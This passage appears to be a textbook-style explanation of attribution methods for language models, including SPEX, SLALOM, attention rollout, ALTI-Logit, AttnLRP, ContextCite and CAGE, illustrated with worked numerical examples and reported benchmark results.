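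The errors have a pattern. The true value is 0.75 too low for the surrogate when both words or neither are present, and 0.75 too high when exactly one is. No slope for a single word can correct this, because the errors depend on the combination. We can measure this with a score for a group of tokens $K$:

$$c(K) = \frac{1}{2^T}\sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap K|}\,F(S)$$

The sign is positive if $S$ contains an even number of tokens from $K$ and negative if it contains an odd number. For the pair "not" and "good", the score is (0 − 0 − 2 − 1)/4 = −0.75, which matches the error in size. Multiplying it by 4 gives −3, the coefficient of $ng$ in the original formula.

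Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) give the example "Her acting never fails to impress" in *SPEX*. Methods with one score per word give positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", although the praise comes from the two words together. Such groups are hard to find in a long text because even 100 tokens contain about 75 million groups of five, too many to score one by one.

SPEX assumes that only a few groups of tokens matter and finds them with a technique from error-correcting codes, which recover messages from noisy signals. It collects the model's scores for a structured set of masked texts. It then switches the same tokens in every text, masking those that were visible and restoring those that were masked, and collects the scores again. Switching only "not" reverses the sign of the contribution from the pair "not" and "good", while switching both words leaves it unchanged. After several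 such changes, the pattern of reversals identifies the group. If many groups matter, their contributions overlap and the method can fail.

Kang and colleagues used SPEX on inputs of up to about 1,000 words or sentences. It predicted the model's output on randomly masked texts up to 20% better than methods that give each token one score. They also applied it to a variant of the trolley problem that GPT-4o mini usually got wrong. In this variant, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. When asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true or false, the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original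 puzzle. The interaction fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because it doesn't show why these words act together.

SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 tokens. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this roughly tenfold by using a pattern in the interaction scores. When a group of tokens had one of the largest scores, the smaller groups formed by leaving out one token usually did too. This held more than 80% of the time on average in the paper's sentiment and image-captioning examples.

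ProxySPEX therefore first fits a stand-in for the language model that takes less compute to run. It masks random sets of tokens, records the model's outputs, and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict each output from the tokens that remain. These are small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. A tree might split first on whether "not" is present and then, within each branch, on whether "good" is present, so it picks up interactions one word at a time. ProxySPEX then calculates the group scores from the trees, without further model calls, and keeps the largest. About 200 scores were enough to preserve prediction quality in two of the tasks.

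The trees do less well when words matter only as a group. Suppose the model's output is 1 if exactly one of two words is present and 0 otherwise. The pair then has a score of −0.5, but each word alone has a score of 0, so splitting on either word first gains nothing. Butler and colleagues confirm this weakness in simulations. They also concede that interactions are harder for people to read than a list of single words.

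For a text of 100 tokens, the methods need roughly this many model calls:

| Method | Model calls | For $T = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $T + 1$ | 101 |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | chosen by the user | often thousands |
| Shapley values, $m$ random orders | $m(T-1) + 2$ | 4,952 for $m = 50$ |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^T$ | about $10^{30}$ |
| SPEX | proportional to $\log T$ at fixed settings | about 20,000 |
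| ProxySPEX | $2\,T\log_2 T$ to $8\,T\log_2 T$ in the tests | about 1,300 to 5,300 |

### What takes the place of a missing token?

All these formulas use the model's score for a text with some tokens absent, but a language model always processes a complete sequence. Someone has to decide what to put in the gap. For the word "report" in "A report about the Impressionists", there are at least four options:

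| Change | What the model might receive | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "A about the Impressionists" | What happens if the text is shorter by this word? |
| Masking | "A ▢ about the Impressionists" | What happens if the model sees a gap here? |
| Random replacement | "A seven about the Impressionists" | How does this word compare with an arbitrary one? |
| Plausible replacement | "A study about the Impressionists" | What does this word add to what its context already suggests? |

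Deleting a token moves all later tokens one position earlier and often breaks the grammar, so the score may partly reflect the broken sentence. Masking keeps the positions, but a decoder model without a mask token needs a filler token, which has effects of its own. Both changes can produce text unlike anything in the training data, which also causes problems when researchers test attributions.

Sarpong and Commey note that random and plausible replacements give the same averages if features are independent, but words in a sentence are not independent. SHAP is defined using plausible replacements, since it averages over inputs that share the known features. But this average is hard to compute, and Lundberg and Lee's approximations assume independence, so in practice SHAP often measures the effect of random replacements instead.

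Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, let the language model itself determine which replacements are plausible. For a response $r$ to a prompt $x$, the score of token $i$ is

$$a_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid x)}{\sum_u P(u \mid x_{-i})\,P(r \mid x_{i \to u})}$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the prompt with position $i$ unknown, and $x_{i \to u}$ is the prompt with token $u$ in that position. The denominator is the probability of the response averaged over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability given the rest of the prompt. A decoder model doesn't directly give this weight, because it depends on the tokens on both sides of the position, but we can compute it from the probabilities of the complete prompts using Bayes' rule. Computing the full sum requires one version of the prompt per vocabulary entry, often tens of thousands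 or more, for each token scored.

Suppose that only "report", "study" and "book" fit the gap, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the model continues with "has" with probability 0.80 after the first two and 0.75 after "book". The weighted average is 0.79, so the score for "report" is log(0.80/0.79), or about 0.01. The score is low even though the verb agrees with "report", because "A" has to be followed by a singular noun, and any singular noun would lead to "has". "A" would probably get a low score too, because "report" on its own is enough to show that the subject is singular. The two words are redundant, like "good" and "great" in the earlier example. Deleting "report" might well give it a much higher score, and both scores could be correct, because deletion and replacement answer different questions. The best test of whether the model uses the subject's number is probably to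 change "A report" to "Reports".

Shilpika and colleagues' score describes the probability distribution over texts that the model has learned, and they make no claim about the model's decision process. Two models with very different internal mechanisms would get the same scores if they assigned the same probabilities.

### Can a transformer behave like a sum?

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, raise a more basic objection to linear surrogates. An additive model's output is a constant plus a fixed contribution from each token. They prove that a transformer cannot be additive, except in trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

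The argument uses a text that repeats one word. Suppose "perfect" contributes 1.5 points. An additive model with a constant of zero then gives 1.5 for "perfect", 3 for "perfect perfect" and 4.5 for three copies. In a transformer, however, each attention head takes a weighted average, with weights that sum to 1. If all positions hold the same token, they all supply the same vector $u$, so the average is $u$ for any number of copies. With two copies, for example, it is $\tfrac12 u + \tfrac12 u = u$. Each position therefore passes the same vector to the next layer as it would with one copy. The same reasoning applies in every layer, so the final output doesn't depend on how often the word appears.

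The proof leaves out the position information that real transformers add to the embeddings. In principle, a model could use this information to count the copies, but Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size could not learn to undo the averaging for all texts. They also trained unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on artificial reviews in which each word added a fixed amount to the log-odds of a positive label. When they repeated "perfect", the models' outputs barely changed, while a simple fully connected network came close to the correct sums. SHAP scores for BERT and GPT-2 were correspondingly too high for short texts and too low for long ones.

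The damage depends on how someone uses the scores. The theorem rules out an exact match on texts of all lengths, but a surrogate only has to approximate the model on altered versions of one text. Masking tokens keeps the length $T$ fixed. With equal attention to every position, the average is then the sum divided by a constant, which an additive surrogate can represent if the remaining steps are linear. Shapley values divide up a difference between two outputs, which works for any function. The objection is strongest against reading a score of 1.5 as a forecast that deleting the word will lower the output by 1.5.

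Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate for classifiers that averages as attention does. In SLALOM, the "softmax-linked additive log odds model", each token has two scores, a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

$$\hat F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_i\, v(x_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s(x_i))}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} \exp(s(x_j))}$$

A token's value is the output when it appears alone, and its importance determines its weight when it appears with others. Suppose that "the" has value 1 and importance 0, and "awful" has value −3 and importance 2.2. When they appear together, their weights are about 0.1 and 0.9, so the output is 0.1 · 1 − 0.9 · 3 = −2.6. "The" is slightly positive on its own but makes little difference next to "awful". Leemann and colleagues found this pattern in a real film review, where "the" had a positive value but very low importance.

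One test measured how well the surrogate, SLALOM, predicts the change in a classifier's output when up to ten random tokens are removed. Its mean squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, which propagates relevance backwards through the layers. The version of SLALOM that achieved this had been fitted to texts with random tokens removed, so its training closely matched the test. In another test, which inserted the highest-scoring words first and so depended only on their ranking, SLALOM and SHAP tied on average. With 5,000 samples, the version fitted to texts with tokens removed took 3.8 seconds per text, compared with 3.9 for LIME, 11.6 for SHAP and 0.02 for integrated gradients.

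SLALOM can represent some interactions, because adding a word changes the weights of all the others. But it can't represent the two-word model. "Not" has value 0 and "good" has value 2, so any weighted average of them lies between 0 and 2, but "not good" scores −1. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM works on single tokens and doesn't cover the meaning of phrases. A score for the pair describes negation more naturally.

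## Do attention weights and layer-by-layer relevance show which tokens were used?

Anyone with access to a transformer's internals can read its attention weights $w_{ij}$, which resemble attribution scores. The forward pass already computes them, and colouring the text by weight produces a convincing heatmap.

### What an attention weight leaves out

A head's output at position $i$ is the sum of all $w_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j = h_j W_{OV}$ is the value vector at position $j$. Suppose a head gives "Impressionists" a weight of 0.9 and "report" a weight of 0.1, but the value vector of "Impressionists" has length 0.1 and that of "report" has length 5. "Impressionists" then contributes a vector of length 0.09 and "report" one of length 0.5. The heatmap would make "Impressionists" look nine times as important, although it contributes less than a fifth as much. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison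 of explanation methods, mentions a correction that accounts for the size of these vectors.

The direction of the vectors matters too. Suppose the value vectors are $(0.1, 0)$ for "Impressionists" and $(0, 5)$ for "report", and a dot product with $(-1, 0.2)$ gives the effect on the logit of "has" minus the logit of "have". "Impressionists" then lowers the difference by 0.09 and "report" raises it by 0.1. Attention weights can't show these opposite signs because they are never negative. They also don't depend on the target, since the model computes them before any logits, so the same heatmap would have to explain both "has" and "have".

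*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why a language model sometimes produces a word that its instructions forbid. In the cases with the strongest pressure towards the word, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These weights therefore barely differed between failures and successes. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal, which does not directly indicate whether the model uses the information.

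### "Attention is not Explanation" and the reply

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied bidirectional LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in both directions. A single attention layer then averages the activations at all positions and passes the result to a classifier. They first compared attention weights with gradient and leave-one-out scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On sentences from film reviews, τ averaged about 0.35 for gradients and 0.3 for leave-one-out. A τ of 0.35 means the two rankings agree on the order of about two thirds of word pairs, compared with half by chance.

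Next, they kept the activations fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a high attention weight. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. For this review, the search moved the attention to other words, such as "was", but the prediction was still 0.01. A reader who saw only the new weights would have concluded that "was" made the model classify the review as negative. However, in hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes, changing the attention did change the prediction.

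One likely reason for these results is that each LSTM activation also contains information from the surrounding words. If the activations at all positions were identical, any set of weights would give the same average. Consistent with this explanation, when Jain and Wallace used a network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, τ for gradients on the film-review sentences rose from about 0.35 to 0.6.

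Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to the altered weights. A trained part of the model computes the attention weights, and it might never produce the ones that the search found. The search also had a lot of freedom, because an average film review in the data gives it 179 weights to adjust for a single output. They therefore trained a complete second model $a$ to imitate the predictions of the original model $b$ while attending to different words. For each text, training minimised

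$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where TVD is the distance between the two predictions, KL is a measure of how far the attention weights $\alpha$ differ, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Such models do exist. One for film reviews classified as well as the original, and its predictions differed by 0.014 on average, while its attention weights differed by 0.405 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. For most datasets, though, changing the attention this way cost more in prediction accuracy than the search by Jain and Wallace had suggested.

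They also tested whether the learned weights are worth explaining. Replacing them with equal weights lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for one set of news articles. In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." When they retrained the model from eight random starting points, the attention weights for notes without diabetes varied a lot between runs, so it is less surprising that Jain and Wallace found alternative weights.

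The last test used fixed attention weights in a simple classifier that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter for the task. On anemia notes, however, the weights from the model trained to attend differently did just as well as the originals.

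The two papers use "explanation" in different senses. Jain and Wallace asked whether the highlighted words are responsible for the output. If very different heatmaps fit the same prediction, none of them can be singled out as the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention offers one possible explanation, and that an alternative doesn't refute it if the explanation only has to be plausible. But they consider it reasonable to require a faithful explanation to be unique, and they say that their own adversarial models should make researchers cautious. The two papers therefore disagree less about faithfulness than their titles suggest. The simple classifier's success shows that attention picks out useful words, but not that the original model's output depended on them in proportion to their weights.

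### Attention rollout

Transformers add a further problem because they stack many attention layers. After the first layer, the activation at the position of "report" also contains information from other tokens, so attention to this position isn't the same as attention to the word.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They ranked the input tokens by attention and by the effect of replacing each token with an "unknown" token. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

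Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input. It averages the weights over all heads in a layer, giving a matrix $\bar W^l$, and mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, which carries each position's old vector forward. It then multiplies the matrices of all layers:

$$A^l = \tfrac12 \bar W^l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A^L A^{L-1} \cdots A^1$$

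Each entry of the product adds up all paths from an input token to a position in the top layer, weighting each path by the product of the weights along it. In the verb-number model, using the product raised the last layer's correlation with the replacement scores from 0.29 to 0.71. The gain was much smaller for DistilBERT on film-review sentences, where the correlation with gradient scores rose only from 0.09 to 0.13. A variant called attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each token. It did about as well as rollout in the last layer of the verb-number model, but its computing time grows with the fourth power of the text length.

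In the verb-number model, every position could attend to the whole text. In a decoder, where each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, rollout favours early tokens. Suppose a text has two tokens, and in every layer the second position gives a weight of 0.6 to the first token and 0.4 to itself. After mixing in the identity, these weights become 0.3 and 0.7. The second token's share of its own position then falls from 0.7 after one layer to 0.49 after two and about 0.01 after twelve. Rollout would assign almost everything to the first token, although no layer gave it a weight above 0.6. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias and recommend normalising for the number of visible positions. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a rival method, tested rollout on a generative decoder. On a question-answering dataset, rollout's average precision in finding the relevant text was 23.1, compared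 with 73.7 for AtMan.

Like attention weights, rollout also ignores value vectors and the target score. It leaves out the feed-forward blocks and assumes that attention and the residual connection always contribute half each. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses the method, but therefore limits its claims to propagation through attention, not the exact evolution of the activations.

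### Following the logit: ALTI-Logit

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, start from the logit instead. If we leave out the final rescaling, the logit of token $w$ is the dot product of the last position's final activation with a vector $u_w$. Since that activation is a sum of the embedding and all later updates, the logit splits into one term for each:

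$$\mathrm{logit}_w = h_T^0 \cdot u_w + \sum_l \mathrm{att}_T^l \cdot u_w + \sum_l \mathrm{ff}_T^l \cdot u_w$$

If we fix the attention weights and the standard deviation by which the model rescales each vector at their measured values, each attention update is a sum over positions, and the update from position $j$ is a linear function of the activation there. The dot product of this update with $u_w$ is the number of logits that position $j$ contributes in this layer, which can be negative. It accounts for both the length and the direction of the value vectors.

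These are still contributions from positions, not from input tokens. ALTI-Logit therefore estimates how much of each input token every activation contains. Within a layer, it measures the share that each position contributed to the new activation, using the actual vectors as well as the weights, and it multiplies these shares across layers as rollout does. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate the step with a model that continues "Once upon a" with "time". In one layer, the positions of "upon" and "a" contribute 10 and 4 logits. "Upon" makes up half of the activation at its own position and a quarter of the one at "a", so its score for this layer is

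$$10 \cdot \tfrac12 + 4 \cdot \tfrac14 = 6$$

The remaining 8 logits go to the other tokens that these two activations contain. Summing over all layers gives each token's final score.

For the choice between "has" and "have", ALTI-Logit explains the difference between the two logits. In GPT-2 small, it attributed "has" to "report". Gradient norms, gradient times input and erasure did not favour "report" on the same example, and their results differed from one another. Ferrando and colleagues found that, on several datasets, ALTI-Logit identified the word that grammatically decides the choice more often than these methods did, especially when that word was far from the prediction.

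The method doesn't divide the feed-forward updates among the tokens. Their contribution to the logit remains a separate term, so the token scores alone do not add up to the logit. If a feed-forward block at the last position combines information from two tokens to favour "has", neither token gets credit for that step.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, also passes through the feed-forward blocks. Researchers designed it to explain image classifiers, and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to measure the relevance of attention heads. LRP gives the output a relevance equal to the target score and passes it backwards one layer at a time. The total should stay the same in every layer:

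$$\sum_i R_i^{0} = \sum_i R_i^{1} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{L} = F$$

Here $R_i^l$ is the relevance of the $i$-th number in layer $l$. A token's attribution score is the sum of the relevances of all entries in its input embedding.

When a layer computes a weighted sum $z_j = \sum_i x_i W_{ij}$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

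If two inputs contribute 6 and −2, then $z = 4$, and an output relevance of 1 becomes 1.5 and −0.5. If they contribute 6 and −5.9, then $z = 0.1$, and the same relevance becomes 60 and −59. The small number $\varepsilon$ limits how large the scores can get, but they then no longer sum exactly to 1. For a nonlinear function applied to single numbers, as in the feed-forward block, LRP passes the relevance on unchanged. It treats the standard deviation in the rescaling step as a constant, as ALTI-Logit does.

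Attention adds products of two computed numbers, such as a weight times an entry of a value vector. An earlier version of LRP for transformers, CP-LRP, treats the attention weight as a constant and sends all relevance to the value vector. This ignores why the head attended where it did. For example, "about" may help a head recognise that "Impressionists" is not the subject and attend to "report" instead, but CP-LRP gives "about" no credit for that. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give each factor half the relevance instead. The two-word model $F = 2g - 3ng$ also contains a product, so we can compare the rules for "not good":

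| Treatment of the product $ng$ | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" constant | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "good" constant | −3 | +2 | −1 |
| Half the relevance to each | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1 |

Splitting the relevance equally gives the same scores as integrated gradients and Shapley values. Holding one word constant gives the scores for one order of adding the words. Conservation holds in every row, so we can't use it to decide which rule is right.

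AttnLRP must then pass the relevance of the attention weights back through the softmax. Its rule amounts to gradient times input for this one layer:

$$R_{z_i} = z_i \Big(R_{w_i} - w_i \sum_k R_{w_k}\Big)$$

where $z_i$ is the raw attention score before the softmax and $w_i$ the weight after it. Suppose a head has raw scores of 2 and 0, and so weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, which have received relevances of 0.6 and 0.2. The rule then gives the raw scores relevances of $2 \cdot (0.6 - 0.88 \cdot 0.8) \approx -0.21$ and 0. A total of 0.8 went in and −0.21 came out, so this step breaks the conservation rule.

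Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, note that one can justify AttnLRP's loss of relevance at the softmax. The softmax produces equal, nonzero weights even if all raw scores are zero, so one can assign the missing relevance to this built-in default. But because of this loss, AttnLRP's token scores don't generally sum to the target score. LRP with constant attention weights has a milder version of this problem, because fixed bias terms in the layers also absorb some relevance.

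According to its abstract, *AttnLRP* needs about as much computation as a single backward pass, after the usual forward pass. Arras and colleagues show how to get the same scores from ordinary backpropagation. For a product $ab$, the program computes $\tfrac12 ab + \tfrac12 ab$ and treats the second term as a constant when it takes gradients. The output stays the same but the gradient halves, so gradient times input gives each factor half the relevance. On Llama-3.2-1B, this was about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as the original software. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) automates LRP further by working on the graph of operations that the backpropagation software records.

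The equal split makes the scores depend on how a product is grouped, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows with $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4 = 24$. If a program computes $(2 \cdot 3) \cdot 4$, the bracket and the 4 each get 12, and the bracket's 12 is then split into 6 and 6, so the scores for 2, 3 and 4 are 6, 6 and 12. If the program computes $2 \cdot (3 \cdot 4)$, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same, so AttnLRP violates implementation invariance, one of the axioms behind integrated gradients. Leave-one-out gives each factor 24 in both cases.

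You et al. confirm the effect in small image classifiers whose attention has no softmax, which lets them regroup the matrix products freely. In a standard transformer, the softmax comes between the two products and fixes their order. The result is therefore more relevant to comparing scores across differently built models than to errors on any one model.

### The 2025 comparison

Arras and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit, LRP with constant attention weights, AttnLRP and two gradient methods on subject–verb agreement. They used about 29,000 natural sentences and six models, and they explained the logit of the predicted verb form minus the logit of the opposite form. A good attribution should give a high score to the verb's subject. A grammar parser identified the subjects, and only correct predictions counted. The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to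 the subject:

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP, constant attention | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
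| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on the Llama models, and ALTI-Logit on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain this difference, since the architectures are largely similar. On Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit also gave high scores to the beginning-of-text token. This may reflect the bias towards early tokens, since ALTI-Logit, like rollout, multiplies shares across layers. Plain gradients did little better than chance on the Llama models. Arras and colleagues left out integrated gradients because it requires choosing settings such as the baseline. Two of the researchers, Lapuschkin and Samek, had also worked on AttnLRP, but they still found ALTI-Logit better on GPT-2.

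The other measures call for some caution. On Llama-3.2-1B, AttnLRP placed only 39% of its positive relevance on the subject, against 13% for random scores. No method reliably gave positive scores only to the subject, and Arras and colleagues concluded that this was the wrong thing to expect. Correct labels can also be hard to obtain. Arras and colleagues found that Ferrando and colleagues had sometimes marked the wrong noun as the subject in a similar test. With corrected labels, ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small was 0.81 instead of about 0.60, where 1 means a subject token always ranks first. Even a correct label only identifies the grammatical subject, which may not be what the model used. A model could rely on the "A" in "A report" instead, and an attribution that correctly showed this would score lower.

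The largest model in the comparison has about 3 billion parameters. Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on larger decoders, including Mixtral 8x7b, and report that it was more faithful than the alternatives. A later study by You and colleagues compared LRP scores with leave-one-out scores for BERT on film reviews. The scores matched more closely when LRP treated attention weights as constant than when it used AttnLRP's rule, even though AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete tokens in order of relevance. Treating the weights as constant helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be better in early ones. Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard, since it gives a score of zero to both of two redundant words.

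## How are long answers and chains of thought attributed?

So far, attribution has meant explaining a single number, usually the logit of the next token. Users more often want to know where a whole sentence or final answer came from, and many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Even for a single token, explaining the difference between two logits (a contrastive target) instead of one logit can change which word receives the highest attribution.

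### "Has", or "has" instead of "have"?

Suppose we remove single words from "A report about the Impressionists" and record how far two logits drop each time. With invented numbers, the result might be:

| Removed word | Drop in "has" | Drop in "have" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "report" | 0.4 | −1.4 | 1.8 |
| "Impressionists" | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

If the target is the logit of "has", "Impressionists" scores higher than "report", perhaps because a verb of either form fits well after "Impressionists". If the target is the logit of "has" minus the logit of "have", "report" scores clearly higher, and "Impressionists" gets a negative score because its plural form favours "have".

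Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapt three methods to this kind of target. Writing $F_t$ for the logit of the chosen token and $F_f$ for that of the alternative, which they call the foil, the scores are

$$\lVert \nabla_i (F_t - F_f) \rVert_1, \qquad \nabla_i (F_t - F_f)\cdot e_i, \qquad \big[F_t(x) - F_t(x_{\setminus i})\big] - \big[F_f(x) - F_f(x_{\setminus i})\big]$$

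For the last two, one can compute the ordinary scores for both tokens and subtract. This doesn't work for the norm. If a word's gradients are $(3, -4)$ for "has" and $(-3, 4)$ for "have", both norms are 7 and their difference is 0, but the gradient of the difference is $(6, -8)$, with a norm of 14. The word pushes the two logits in opposite directions, and a contrastive explanation should reflect that.

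GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Yin and Neubig found that ordinary gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why a word ending in "-ing" follows, but not why it is "barking". A contrastive explanation addresses why the model predicted "barking" rather than a chosen alternative, called the foil. It highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" when the foil is "walking". The user therefore has to choose a foil, and no single explanation of "barking" covers every foil.

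They also tested 12 types of grammatical contrast on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). Contrastive scores generally matched the words that decide the grammar more closely than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. For most methods, the advantage of contrastive scores grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction.

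### From one token to a whole statement

For a statement $r$ of $m$ tokens, the usual target is its log probability, which is a sum over tokens:

$$\log P(r \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log P(r_k \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{k-1})$$

Leave-one-out, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values are all linear in the target score, so each method's scores for the statement are the sums of its scores for the statement's tokens.

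When a passage's score is summed over the answer's tokens, many small effects can outweigh a large one. If removing the passage lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.1, that token contributes 2.2 to the score. A filler word whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.98 contributes 0.01, but 300 such words contribute 3. So it often makes sense to explain one short claim instead of the full answer.

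Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, trace a generated statement back to the documents in the prompt. Their method applies LIME's procedure to whole sentences, without the distance weights. Let $f(v)$ be the probability that the model would still write the same statement if only the sentences marked 1 in $v$ remained. ContextCite fits the surrogate to the log-odds of this probability over $n$ random subsets:

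$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \Big(\log\tfrac{f(v_k)}{1 - f(v_k)} - b - w \cdot v_k\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so they suit a linear function better than probabilities do. The last term pushes most slopes to exactly zero, which fits Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that usually only a few sentences matter for a given statement. The term also reduces the number of model calls needed. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was roughly the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

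Leave-one-out would have needed one call for each of the 98 sentences, and it underrates redundant ones.

A citation should support a statement, whereas ContextCite is meant to find the text that led the model to write it. If the model misreads a sentence, that sentence should get a high score even though it doesn't support the statement. If the model relies on what it learned in training, no sentence should get a high score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that showing a model the attributed sentences greatly improved its ability to check its own statements. They also used the scores to find text that an attacker had planted in the context.

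To attribute a statement in the middle of an answer, ContextCite keeps the earlier part of the answer fixed. Suppose an answer gives a temperature in Celsius, taken from one of the documents, and converts it to Fahrenheit in the next sentence. Removing that document barely affects the second sentence, because the model can still convert the Celsius value in the first.

### Influence through earlier sentences

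The same gap appears in any method that scores only the prompt. Suppose a prompt reads "Ann buys 3 boxes of 4 pens. She gives 2 pens away", followed by the question of how many she has left. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12", "12 − 2 = 10" and "The answer is 10". An attribution method might give these shares, where each row explains one generated sentence:

| Generated sentence | "3 boxes of 4" | "gives 2 away" | "3 × 4 = 12" | "12 − 2 = 10" |
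|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 4 = 12" | 1 | 0 | | |
| "12 − 2 = 10" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| "The answer is 10" | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

In the prompt columns of the last row, the boxes get 0 and the gift gets 0.2. But the answer also depends on the boxes through the two calculations. Multiplying the shares along this path gives the boxes 0.8 · 0.6 · 1 = 0.48. The gift gets 0.2 directly and 0.8 · 0.4 = 0.32 through the second calculation, for a total of 0.52.

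This is the calculation behind CAGE, short for "context attribution via graph explanations", which Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose. It can use any attribution method to score each generated sentence against everything before it. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its sum. With the results in a matrix $A$, the total influence over all paths is

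$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $A^k$ covers the paths with $k$ steps. The series ends by itself, because no sentence can influence an earlier one.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct attribution on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five base methods. In one test, they mixed irrelevant sentences into school maths problems and measured coverage, the fraction of the needed sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. In the pen example, direct attribution would have a coverage of 0 and CAGE 1. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. Most of this gain came from base methods that remove or replace sentences. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, coverage rose from 0.26 to 0.44 with simple removal but fell slightly, from 0.16 to 0.15, with integrated gradients.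 In tests that delete the highest-scoring sentences first, CAGE did better in all 80 reported comparisons, by an average of 11% on two datasets and 16% on the maths problems.

These results make a good case for following the paths, but the coverage measure assumes that the model used every needed sentence about equally. Converting raw scores to shares also loses information, because scores of 0.01 and 0.03 become 0.25 and 0.75, just as 10 and 30 do. A sentence that hardly depends on anything therefore looks the same as one with strong sources. Setting negative scores to zero discards evidence against a statement. Walker and Ewetz defend this step because signed scores become unstable when multiplied along long paths.

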